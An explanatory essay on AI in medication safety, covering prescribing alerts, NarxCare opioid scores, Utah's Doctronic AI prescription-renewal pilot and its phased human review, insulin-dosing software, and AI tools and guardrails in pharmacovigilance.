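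Making alerts harder to override can also harm patients. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a near-total block on prescribing warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which increases the risk of bleeding. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the blocks and 14% of the ordinary warnings. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

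Fewer, more accurate alerts would be better. At an Israeli hospital, Segal, Segev and colleagues (2019) tested software that learns normal prescribing patterns and flags orders that look unusual for the patient. It flagged only 0.4% of orders. Reviewers judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid, and doctors changed later orders after 43% of them. These figures cover only the alerts that appeared, and a system that rarely interrupts may also miss more errors. To count the missed errors, someone has to check a sample of the orders the system didn't flag.

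### Pharmacists working with AI

Pharmacists checked doctors' prescriptions long before software did, and some errors still get past them. In *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies*, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) inspected 4,481 filled prescriptions in the United States and found errors in 77 (1.7%), five of which they judged clinically important.

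Software could help by choosing which prescriptions a pharmacist should examine. Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020) trained a model on records from a Paris hospital to find orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention. It found about three-quarters of them, and about three-quarters of the orders it flagged were real problems, a far higher share than for most interaction alerts. But if the hospital's pharmacists looked only at flagged orders, about a quarter of the problems would reach patients unless somebody else noticed them.

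Language models can also act as a second checker. A Singapore study, *Large Language Model as Clinical Decision Support System Augments Medication Safety in 16 Clinical Specialties* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), tested this on 40 patient cases that the researchers wrote to include 91 prescribing errors. It compared pharmacists alone, a language model alone, and pharmacists with the model. Pharmacists with the model were the most accurate, at 61%. For errors that could cause serious harm, their accuracy was 1.5 times that of pharmacists alone.

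This is one of the cases in which a person and a model together outperform either alone, but they still missed 39% of the errors, and 43% of the problems they reported were not errors the researchers had planted. The test cases were also deliberately difficult and full of mistakes. A pharmacist who sees one error in 60 prescriptions may respond differently to the model's warnings.

Doctors often write directions in shorthand, such as "1 tab po qd", which pharmacy staff turn into "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily". *Large Language Models for Preventing Medication Direction Errors in Online Pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that Amazon Pharmacy tested in its ordinary work to draft these directions. A language model extracts the dose, frequency and other details, and fixed pharmacy rules assemble them and stop anything that looks unsafe. Near misses, which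 are errors that someone corrected before they reached a patient, fell by 33% while the pharmacy used MEDIC.

An error is counted as a near miss only if somebody catches it. The more likely explanation for the fall in near misses is that the drafts contained fewer errors, because MEDIC also did well on 1,200 prescriptions that experts had reviewed. But automation bias could also cause a fall, if staff trusted the drafts and stopped noticing mistakes. A pharmacy can find out which happened by rechecking a random sample of the directions it sends out.

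The order of the checks also affects how much a second checker helps. If pharmacists have approved 10,000 prescriptions, of which 170 are wrong, and software then catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct prescriptions, the pharmacists have only 234 prescriptions to recheck: 136 with real errors and 98 false alarms. Because the software runs after the pharmacists decide, its output can't influence their first decision. But it helps much less if it misses the same errors as the pharmacists, and they may take less care if they know it will check their work.

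### Opioid risk scores

American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, which doctors and pharmacists consult before they prescribe or dispense an opioid. Many of these databases display scores from NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health. A patient gets separate scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and another for the risk of overdose. The inputs include doses, overlapping prescriptions, and how many prescribers and pharmacies the patient has used.

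These inputs can reveal real danger. If three doctors each prescribe an opioid without knowing about the others, the database may be the only place that shows the total dose. But a patient with a rare cancer may also see three specialists and use whichever pharmacy has the drug in stock. The number of prescribers is a proxy for misuse that works badly for people with complicated illnesses. The software that Obermeyer's team studied similarly used cost as a proxy for illness.

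WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021), by Maia Szalavitz, describes how a hospital stopped giving opioids to Kathryn, a Michigan woman with endometriosis, and sent her home. Her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn eventually learned that the database listed controlled drugs prescribed by vets for her dogs under her name. Anyone who had asked her about those prescriptions could have quickly resolved the confusion.

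NarxCare reports carry a warning that the scores should not be the sole reason to provide or refuse a drug. Doctors and pharmacists still have reasons to refuse based on a high score alone. If a doctor prescribes to a high-scoring patient and the patient overdoses, the doctor may have to explain the decision to a licensing board or a court. If the doctor refuses, the patient may suffer at home or look for opioids elsewhere, but nobody is likely to investigate. A pharmacist faces much the same choice with less information about the patient.

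Refusing opioids can also be more dangerous than providing them. Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids*, followed 113,618 American patients. Patients had 9.3 overdose or withdrawal events per 100 person-years after doctors began reducing their dose, compared with 5.5 in periods without a reduction. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already getting worse, so the study doesn't prove that tapering caused the difference. Still, a high NarxCare score doesn't show that a patient would be safer without opioids, because NarxCare doesn't estimate the effect of withholding them.

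The evidence behind the scores is also limited. Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) compared the narcotic score with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. That comparison tests whether the score identifies risky use but not whether it predicts overdoses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned in its 2022 opioid guideline that scores from these databases had not been validated against outcomes such as overdose and should not replace clinical judgement.

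The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* (2022) that the FDA should regulate such scores as medical devices. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit group, petitioned the agency to act against NarxCare. Bamboo Health's best defence is that the screen also shows the prescriptions behind a score, so clinicians can judge for themselves. But the scores may fail the FDA's fourth criterion, independent review, because a list of prescriptions doesn't explain how the secret formula weighs them. If the FDA treated the scores as a device, it could require the company to show how well they work.

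### Utah's renewal pilot

Alerts and scores leave the prescription to a doctor, but Utah plans to let software issue some prescriptions before a doctor has seen them. The state announced the programme in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), calling it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in decisions about renewals. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs the software. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time to gather evidence.

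The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's software handles a request to renew a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it sends the request to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

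The original drug list had 192 entries. Many were fairly harmless, such as vitamin E and allergy tablets, but the list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can itself cause dangerous ones.

The agreement reduces review by doctors in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
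| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The software therefore starts with a human in the loop and would end with one on the loop.

Doctronic had little evidence about renewals before the launch. It told Fortune (2026) that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the agreement, this figure comes from 500 urgent-care consultations and measures how often the software and the doctors agreed on a treatment plan for a new complaint. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Deciding how to treat a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), criticised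 the limited evidence and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. She also worried that patients would miss other preventive care, because doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see them.

### The medical board's objection

The doctors on the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April the board asked the state to suspend it immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and check for side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

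The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because practising clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch and a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also said that the board's role was advisory, and suggested that it had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. According to the Utah Medical Board's minutes (2026), the board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting on 21 May and voted to meet the AI office about the pilots.

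The state's reply answered the demand for immediate suspension well but responded weakly to the board's main concern, which was what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal. The American College of Physicians later urged the board to oppose ending those approvals until clear, independently validated evidence showed that doing so was safe.

The AI office answered more fully in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, arguing that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. A covering doctor may clear a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs from dispensing records alone. About 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary-care provider, so for some patients the realistic alternative is running out of their medicine.

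But the office also conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but doesn't reliably show falling kidney function, a new pregnancy, or a specialist's note that the patient should stop a drug. An emergency doctor may lack these records too, but can examine the patient. The office considered requiring access to a full health record or a video visit, but decided that Doctronic should recommend one of them and record why patients decline.

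The office justified this choice partly by saying that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should have current laboratory results on file, and that those on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, limiting steroid renewals, and removing flecainide from the list. These changes are sensible, but the state made or proposed them only after doctors and pharmacists had criticised a list that its own reviewers had approved.

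Both sides are guessing about the quality of ordinary renewals. The office admits that national data on how carefully doctors review them are limited. Utah could measure this by sending the same renewal requests to Doctronic and to ordinary clinics, then asking independent doctors with the full health records to judge both sets of decisions.

### Reading the first results

The state published figures for the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

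| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI proposed a renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor accepted it | about 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second accepted it | about 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted it | about 22 |
| **AI escalated the request to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | about 193 |
| Doctor judged it overcautious | about 87 |

The first doctor accepted 655 of the 720 proposed renewals, or 91%. The state also reports a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had not accepted, and accepted 43 of them, so the second review could only raise the total. If an equally strict second doctor had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals, we would expect that doctor to question about 43 of those. Both doctors would then have accepted about 612 renewals,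 or 85%.

On the same assumption, two doctors would agree about 88% of the time. This fits the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is a respectable result for the software, but it also means that a doctor's approval is a rough measure of whether a renewal is safe.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention black stools and the software didn't ask, the doctor would see no sign of bleeding in the record and approve the blood thinner. Agreement between the doctor and the software therefore can't reveal an error that they share. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said at the May meeting that the AI's interpretation could only be as good as the information it received.

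The first doctor's 65 or so requests for more information are therefore among the most useful results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that these doctors wanted, for example, confirmatory laboratory results. It would help to know how often the extra information changed the decision. In an earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that reviewers had rated the disagreements as at most a minor-to-moderate risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

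Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that doctors thought it had escalated needlessly. This could spare some of those 87 patients a wait. But it would also change the software the doctors had tested, which might then renew some of the other 193 requests it had escalated. Doctors should review the borderline cases again after any change, before the state counts the old results towards the next phase.

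### What a sample can miss

If a share $p$ of renewals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no errors is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it looks:

| True error rate | No errors in 100 | No errors in 250 | No errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 78% | 37% |

If doctors found no errors in Utah's first 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using a 95% confidence limit. At 10,000 renewals a year, that would be about 120 errors. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 2%.

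In phase three, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month. If there were 1,000 renewals a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would contain no errors more than a third of the time, and a 5% sample would contain none 61% of the time. Repeated samples would eventually reveal the problem, but patients would keep receiving wrong renewals until then.

Another weakness of the original rule was that the 250 patients could be taking almost any drug on the list. Only five of the list's 192 entries were blood thinners or similar drugs, so the state might have moved to phase two after doctors had checked mostly prescriptions for statins and allergy tablets. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. If the groups match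 the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of about 250.

That is a big improvement, but 250 is a small number for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed. The state could have doctors review more of the riskier renewals and fewer of the vitamin renewals. It could also compare a random sample of renewals with patients' full clinic records, because reviewing more of the AI's own notes wouldn't reveal what it failed to ask.

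### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

Doctors were still approving every Doctronic prescription renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The state had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and had started an independent evaluation. The agreement's 12-month term ran to October 2026. The office can grant up to two one-year extensions, neither automatic.

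The office also tightened its position on liability. Under Doctronic's terms of service, the company could not be liable for malpractice, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now states in its published answers that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for the AI. Every prescription carries the name and licence of a human doctor. In phases two and three, that doctor could be answerable for a prescription that went out before anyone had seen it. This would resemble Elish's moral crumple zone unless the doctor also has the power to change how the software works.

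Utah has also approved software that goes further. Since 5 October, an app from Nolla Health has been able to choose a first treatment for acne from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then checks at least 10% each month. Even if the first 100 reviews find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is easier to accept when the likely harm is dry or peeling skin. Nolla met the licensing board before it got approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

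### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

In 2025 the FDA cleared software from UpDoc, a company that grew out of research at Stanford, to give patients insulin dosing instructions within limits that a clinician sets. The software changes doses, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do, and a mistake with insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. Even so, UpDoc's task is in some ways easier to oversee.

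A doctor might instruct the software to raise a patient's dose by two units if their morning blood sugar stays above the target for three days, to lower it after any low reading, and never to exceed 40 units. The patient reports a reading each day, and these readings soon show whether the last change worked. The doctor has already made the main judgement about this patient, and the software applies it more often than a clinic could. A renewal of prednisone has no such daily measurement, and harm such as bone loss may take months to appear.

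Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*. They randomised 32 patients to a voice assistant on a smart speaker or to standard care for eight weeks. Patients with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach their optimal dose, while most patients in standard care had not reached it after 56 days. Thirteen of the 16 patients with the assistant got their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in standard care.

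The benefit is large for such a small trial, and the comparison group makes it easier to attribute the improvement to the software. Utah has no similar evidence for Doctronic yet. But 16 patients are far too few to establish safety. Even if none of them had a severe episode of low blood sugar, the true rate over eight weeks could be as high as 17%. The doctor's limits reduce this risk only if the doctor chose them well and revises them when the patient loses weight, stops eating or develops kidney disease.

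The two systems also face different regulators. UpDoc went through federal review as a medical device. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. For now, Utah's AI office therefore has to decide largely on its own when the evidence is good enough to stop checking each renewal in advance.

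## Monitoring the safety of medicines

If a new drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 people, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases. Drug companies and regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected side effects after a drug reaches the market. They have used simple statistical software for this work, known as pharmacovigilance, since the late 1990s, and AI tools now exist for almost every step.

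Human reviewers have less information in drug-safety monitoring than in prescribing. A doctor who doubts a suggested prescription can examine the patient, but a drug-safety assessor usually has only a written report, and may be reading it because software put it near the top of a list.

### From one report to a new warning

Suppose a doctor in Osaka prescribes a new arthritis drug, and three weeks later the patient develops jaundice, a yellowing of the skin that is a sign of liver trouble. The doctor tells the manufacturer, which creates an individual case safety report. This is the standard record of a suspected side effect in one patient, and it doesn't require proof that the drug was the cause. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) lists the four things that the drug company GSK requires of a valid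 report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and a suspected GSK product.

The report then passes through several steps before it can affect anyone else's treatment. The table shows a typical division of the work.

| Step | What AI can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Translate the report, extract the drug, dates and symptoms, and draft questions about missing facts | Whether the report is valid and what else to ask the doctor |
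| Coding | Match "yellow skin" to a standard medical term | Which term to use when several would fit |
| Duplicate removal | Estimate whether two reports describe the same event | Whether doubtful pairs really match |
| Signal detection | Calculate whether the drug and liver injury appear together unusually often | Which drugs and events to screen, and where to set the threshold |
| Triage | Rank the combinations and find related reports and papers | Whether the effect is already known, and whether it deserves a full investigation |
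| Evaluation | Search and summarise trials, studies and earlier reports | Whether the drug probably causes the injury |
| Label change | Summarise existing labels | Whether to add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it |

Some of these tools are in routine use. CIOMS lists automatic coding of drug names in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of reports, and detection of duplicate reports in VigiBase and at the FDA. Sweden's medicines agency uses software to triage individual reports. Much of the other work on AI for drug safety is still experimental.

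If the statistics and the triage suggest a new link between the drug and liver injury, the company or regulator has a safety signal. Investigators then look for the same injury in trial data, health records and laboratory studies. If the evidence is strong enough, the EMA's safety committee can recommend a warning for the EU, and the FDA can require one in the United States.

Experts who evaluate a signal can judge only the reports that reach them. MedDRA, the standard dictionary of side effects, has about 28,000 preferred terms. If software codes the Osaka report as "jaundice" and an analyst counts only reports coded "liver injury", the patient is not counted, and a liver specialist who reads the other 20 reports cannot tell that one is missing.

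### The proportional reporting ratio

The usual statistical method, disproportionality analysis, checks whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for other drugs. Its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports for the drug that mention the event, and $b$ is the number that don't. The corresponding numbers for all other drugs are $c$ and $d$.

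Suppose the database has 1,000 reports for the arthritis drug, 20 of which mention liver injury. It has 200,000 reports for other drugs, 1,000 of which mention liver injury. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4.

Now suppose a newspaper runs a story about the drug and liver damage, and doctors report 30 more liver injuries that they would otherwise have left unreported. The drug now has 50 such reports out of 1,030, or 4.9%, and the ratio rises to about 9.7, even though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

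A statistical test doesn't correct for this. According to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, the EMA uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio. A common rule flags a drug and event when there are at least three reports and the lower limit of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is at least 1. In this example, the extra reports raise the lower limit from 2.6 before the story to 7.6 after it, making the association look both larger and more certain.

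Publicity distorts the ratio because reporting is largely voluntary. Doctors are also more likely to report a reaction to a new drug than a familiar reaction to an old one. The database doesn't record how many people take each drug. A ratio of 4 could come from 20 injuries among 2,000 users, which would be alarming, or from 20 among two million, which might be fewer than chance alone would produce.

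The ratio can also change because of reports about other drugs. If a scandal about a different medicine adds 1,000 reports of liver injury to the database, the ratio for the arthritis drug falls from 4 to about 2, which could make a real problem harder to see.

Confounding by indication occurs when the reason for taking a drug, rather than the drug itself, explains the event. A drug for alcohol dependence will attract reports of liver injury even if it is harmless, because many of its users already have damaged livers. Duplicate reports can also inflate the ratio. If five of the 20 reports are duplicates because the hospital and the manufacturer both reported the same cases, removing them cuts the ratio from 4 to 3. A report may also omit medical history that would explain the injury, such as an earlier hepatitis B infection.

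Someone therefore has to investigate before a high ratio leads to a warning, but it is still useful for deciding where to look. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* reports that, in the Australian state of Victoria, the ratio showed a strong signal for fever and a weaker one for allergy. The team planned a weekly table of alerts for epidemiologists to review as the first step in a longer investigation.

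### Does better ranking find more signals?

VigiBase held more than 21 million reports by the end of 2019. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses this database for the WHO programme, can investigate only a small fraction of the combinations of drugs and events. In 2014 the centre adopted vigiRank, a model that ranks these combinations. The ranking depends on disproportionate reporting, how many reports are recent, how many are well documented, how many include a written account of the case, and how many countries they come from.

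These additions partly reproduce the judgement of an experienced assessor. Three detailed reports from three countries are more convincing than ten bare entries from one clinic, even if the reporting ratio is the same.

*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) compared the model's first results in real use with the centre's results from 2009 to 2013, when the centre screened by disproportionality alone. In both periods, the screening covered new drugs and serious types of event, with at most 30 reports for each combination of drug and event.

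| | vigiRank, 2014 | Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments by staff | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent for in-depth assessment | 18 | 215 |
| Judged to be signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Initial assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |

Staff therefore did far fewer initial assessments for each signal they found. With vigiRank, one in three cases sent to the experts became a signal, compared with about one in 11 before. This is good evidence that a model can usefully direct people's attention, and it comes from the centre's ordinary work rather than a test on old data.

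The evidence is still thin. The difference was statistically significant, but would not have been with five vigiRank signals instead of six. Staff and working methods had also changed between the periods, although Caster and colleagues argue that this should have had little effect on which cases the experts finally judged to be signals. All five researchers worked at the centre that developed the model.

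The comparison also can't show how many real harms each method missed, because staff assessed only the 194 highest-scoring combinations. A "signal" here was a decision to send a written warning to the countries in the WHO programme, not proof that the drug caused harm.

People decided what happened at each stage. Staff classified each combination as already on the label, not a signal, or worth an in-depth assessment, and could also keep it under review. A medical doctor checked every decision to go ahead with an in-depth assessment. Caster and colleagues describe no similar check on dismissals, although a tired assessor could dismiss a real signal. A second person could recheck a sample of the dismissed combinations.

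The Dutch drug-safety centre, Lareb, got a similar result from its own model. *A prediction model‐based algorithm for computer‐assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions* (Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues, 2018) reported possible signals in 19.4% of the model's 800 highest-ranked combinations, compared with 12.3% when combinations were ranked by the number of reports and a reporting ratio. This was a theoretical comparison of two lists, so it is weaker evidence of what happens when staff use the model than vigiRank's results are.

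### Deciding whether the drug was to blame

In causality assessment, assessors judge whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction. They consider whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, faded when the patient stopped, and came back if the patient took it again. They also look for other causes and consider whether the drug's chemistry makes the effect plausible.

Experts often disagree about whether a drug caused a suspected reaction. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (1981), Naranjo, Busto and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists independently rate 63 suspected reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. Agreement between pairs of assessors ranged from 38% to 63%.

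The same assessors then used a scale of ten questions with a fixed number of points for each answer, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%. The Osaka patient's case would score two points because her jaundice began after she started the drug, one if it faded when she stopped, and one if blood tests confirmed the liver damage. A total of four makes the drug a "possible" cause. If her doctor ruled out hepatitis, alcohol and other explanations, two more points would make the drug a "probable" cause.

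Software could easily add up these points. Finding out whether anyone tested her for hepatitis is harder, and the report may not include this. AI can help by drafting a letter to the doctor, but someone must still notice which missing fact matters. Benaïche et al. (2025) report that a ChatGPT-based tool made case documentation more efficient in one company's pharmacovigilance department after two hours of training.

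As in Utah's renewal pilot, agreement isn't proof of accuracy. This makes it hard to test AI on causality, because researchers usually mark its answers against those of experts. Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination in *Off‑the‑Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*. If a model disagrees with an expert in a test like this, the expert could be wrong.

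Robert Ball of the FDA and colleagues describe a related difficulty in *Trust but verify* (2024), a viewpoint on the agency's experience with AI for assessing case reports. FDA safety reviewers accepted some algorithms and rejected others. Ball and colleagues argue that acceptance depends mainly on whether reviewers trust an algorithm, and that trust is hard to achieve when the algorithm judges whether a medicine caused the reported event, because nobody has clearly defined how experts make that judgment. Experts have general principles, such as looking at timing and alternative causes, but no agreed way to weigh them in a particular case.

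This weakens a common argument for human review, that people, unlike software, can explain their reasoning. An FDA reviewer can give reasons for blaming a drug, but another reviewer may weigh the same reasons differently. Ball and colleagues call for research on how people infer causes from case reports, and for better ways to measure an algorithm's uncertainty. Both would help, and if the agency could state its reasoning more precisely, it could also check its human reviewers more easily.

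*Confident but unsupported* (2026), an audit of language models on drug-induced liver injury, warns that a model may treat a lack of retrieved evidence as a sign that a drug is safe. If a drug has been on sale for only three months, the absence of published cases of liver failure is very weak evidence of safety. Before relying on a summary that calls the risk low, an assessor should ask how many people have taken the drug and for how long.

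### Guardrails for language models

Hakim and colleagues tested ways to catch a language model's errors before they reach an assessor. They trained a fairly small model on GSK's past reports and had it turn 210 Japanese reports into English narratives. Drug-safety experts then checked the results.

The translations were poor. Experts found at least one error about side effects in 66% of them, about dates or times in 60%, and about drug names in 59%. In 12.6%, they judged that mistakes would change how a reader interpreted the case. Newer models may translate much better, so these rates are a poor guide to what a company would get today. But even a rare error can be serious if the translated report lists a drug the Osaka patient never took.

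The team therefore added guardrails, which are automatic checks on what goes into or comes out of a model. One guardrail compares the drug names in the Japanese original with those in the English version, using dictionaries that link brand names to generic ones. If a name appears in only one version, the system holds the report for correction. In a random sample of 20 reports, this check caught every drug name the model had invented.

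That is encouraging, but the sample was small. Even if all 20 reports had contained an invented name, the check could still miss up to 14% of them in wider use. It also can't recognise a misspelled name that isn't in its dictionaries. A similar check on side effects had trouble even with human translations, perhaps because people describe symptoms in ordinary words that aren't in the dictionary.

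Two other guardrails estimate uncertainty. One flags documents that don't resemble a side-effect report, such as a Wikipedia article, and it separated these from real reports fairly well, with a C-statistic of 0.80. The other highlights words where the model's uncertainty was high. Surprisingly, more accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty scores. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overconfident in the cases it got wrong. If so, a reviewer who prioritized heavily highlighted reports would spend the most time on the better translations.

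The check on drug names is more useful for oversight because it tests for a specific error and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. It also works before anyone reads the translation. Hakim and colleagues point out that a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember the false version as true. GSK paid for the study and employs seven of the nine researchers, so an independent test on another company's reports would be valuable.

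### The CIOMS report on oversight

The CIOMS report, published on 4 December 2025, tries to set common principles for all this work. Regulators, academics and drug company staff wrote it, and CIOMS received over 1,000 comments from 46 organisations on the draft. The report isn't law, and it avoids detailed technical rules because the technology changes quickly.

CIOMS's main principle is that oversight should match the risk. Following the FDA, it says risk depends on how much the AI output influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A mistake will rarely matter much if software only suggests which of two similar terms to use for a rash, but if it closes an investigation into liver failure without anyone reading the reports, a mistake could leave thousands of people taking a dangerous drug.

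CIOMS says some human oversight is always necessary. A company may run a process in which nobody approves or monitors individual outputs (no person in or on the loop), but it should justify this with a documented risk assessment and have documented measures in place to reduce the risk. A regulator who later asks why nobody saw a report of liver failure could then find out who accepted that risk and on what evidence.

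Human reviewers need quality control too. CIOMS warns that human review doesn't guarantee accurate outputs, and that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. To counter automation bias, it suggests giving staff simulated wrong outputs in a training environment. It also recommends checking more outputs when a system is new and reducing the checks only as evidence accumulates. After an update, it recommends concentrating the checks on what has changed.

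These are sensible recommendations, but CIOMS sets no general error rate at which a company should stop using a tool or retrain its reviewers. It also acknowledges that pharmacovigilance has little experience of testing people and AI as a team. A company could therefore follow the principles, document everything and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

CIOMS borrows a rule from Ball and his FDA colleague Gerald Dal Pan about which tasks to automate. Machines should do the tasks they do well, and experts should keep the tasks that they do well and machines do badly. Removing names from reports and coding drugs and side effects may need little human involvement. Judging whether a drug caused an event often needs a person, because the explanation may depend on facts that aren't in the data. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*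 (2026) similarly finds that narrow tasks with checkable answers are closer to practical use than autonomous reasoning about drug safety.

Mistakes in simple tasks can affect harder ones. CIOMS gives the example of "AF" in a report, which could be a person's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Software that removes it to protect privacy may delete part of the patient's medical history. An assessor might then blame a drug for a stroke that the heart condition could explain.

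### Finding duplicates among a million reports

Duplicate removal, one of the eight use cases in the CIOMS report, shows that the right kind of oversight depends on how an output is used. Databases have used AI to remove duplicates since at least the 2010s. Hand-written rules are easier to set up but work less well.

Suppose a database holds a million reports and 10% of them have a single duplicate. Of the 500 billion possible pairs of reports, only 50,000, or about 1 in 10 million, are duplicates. A tool that finds 90% of the duplicates and wrongly matches one in a million other pairs would produce 45,000 correct matches and 500,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its matches would be right.

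The same tool would look almost perfect on a test set in which half the pairs were duplicates. A company should therefore ask the vendor how common duplicates were in the test set, and check a random sample of the matches the tool finds in the company's own database.

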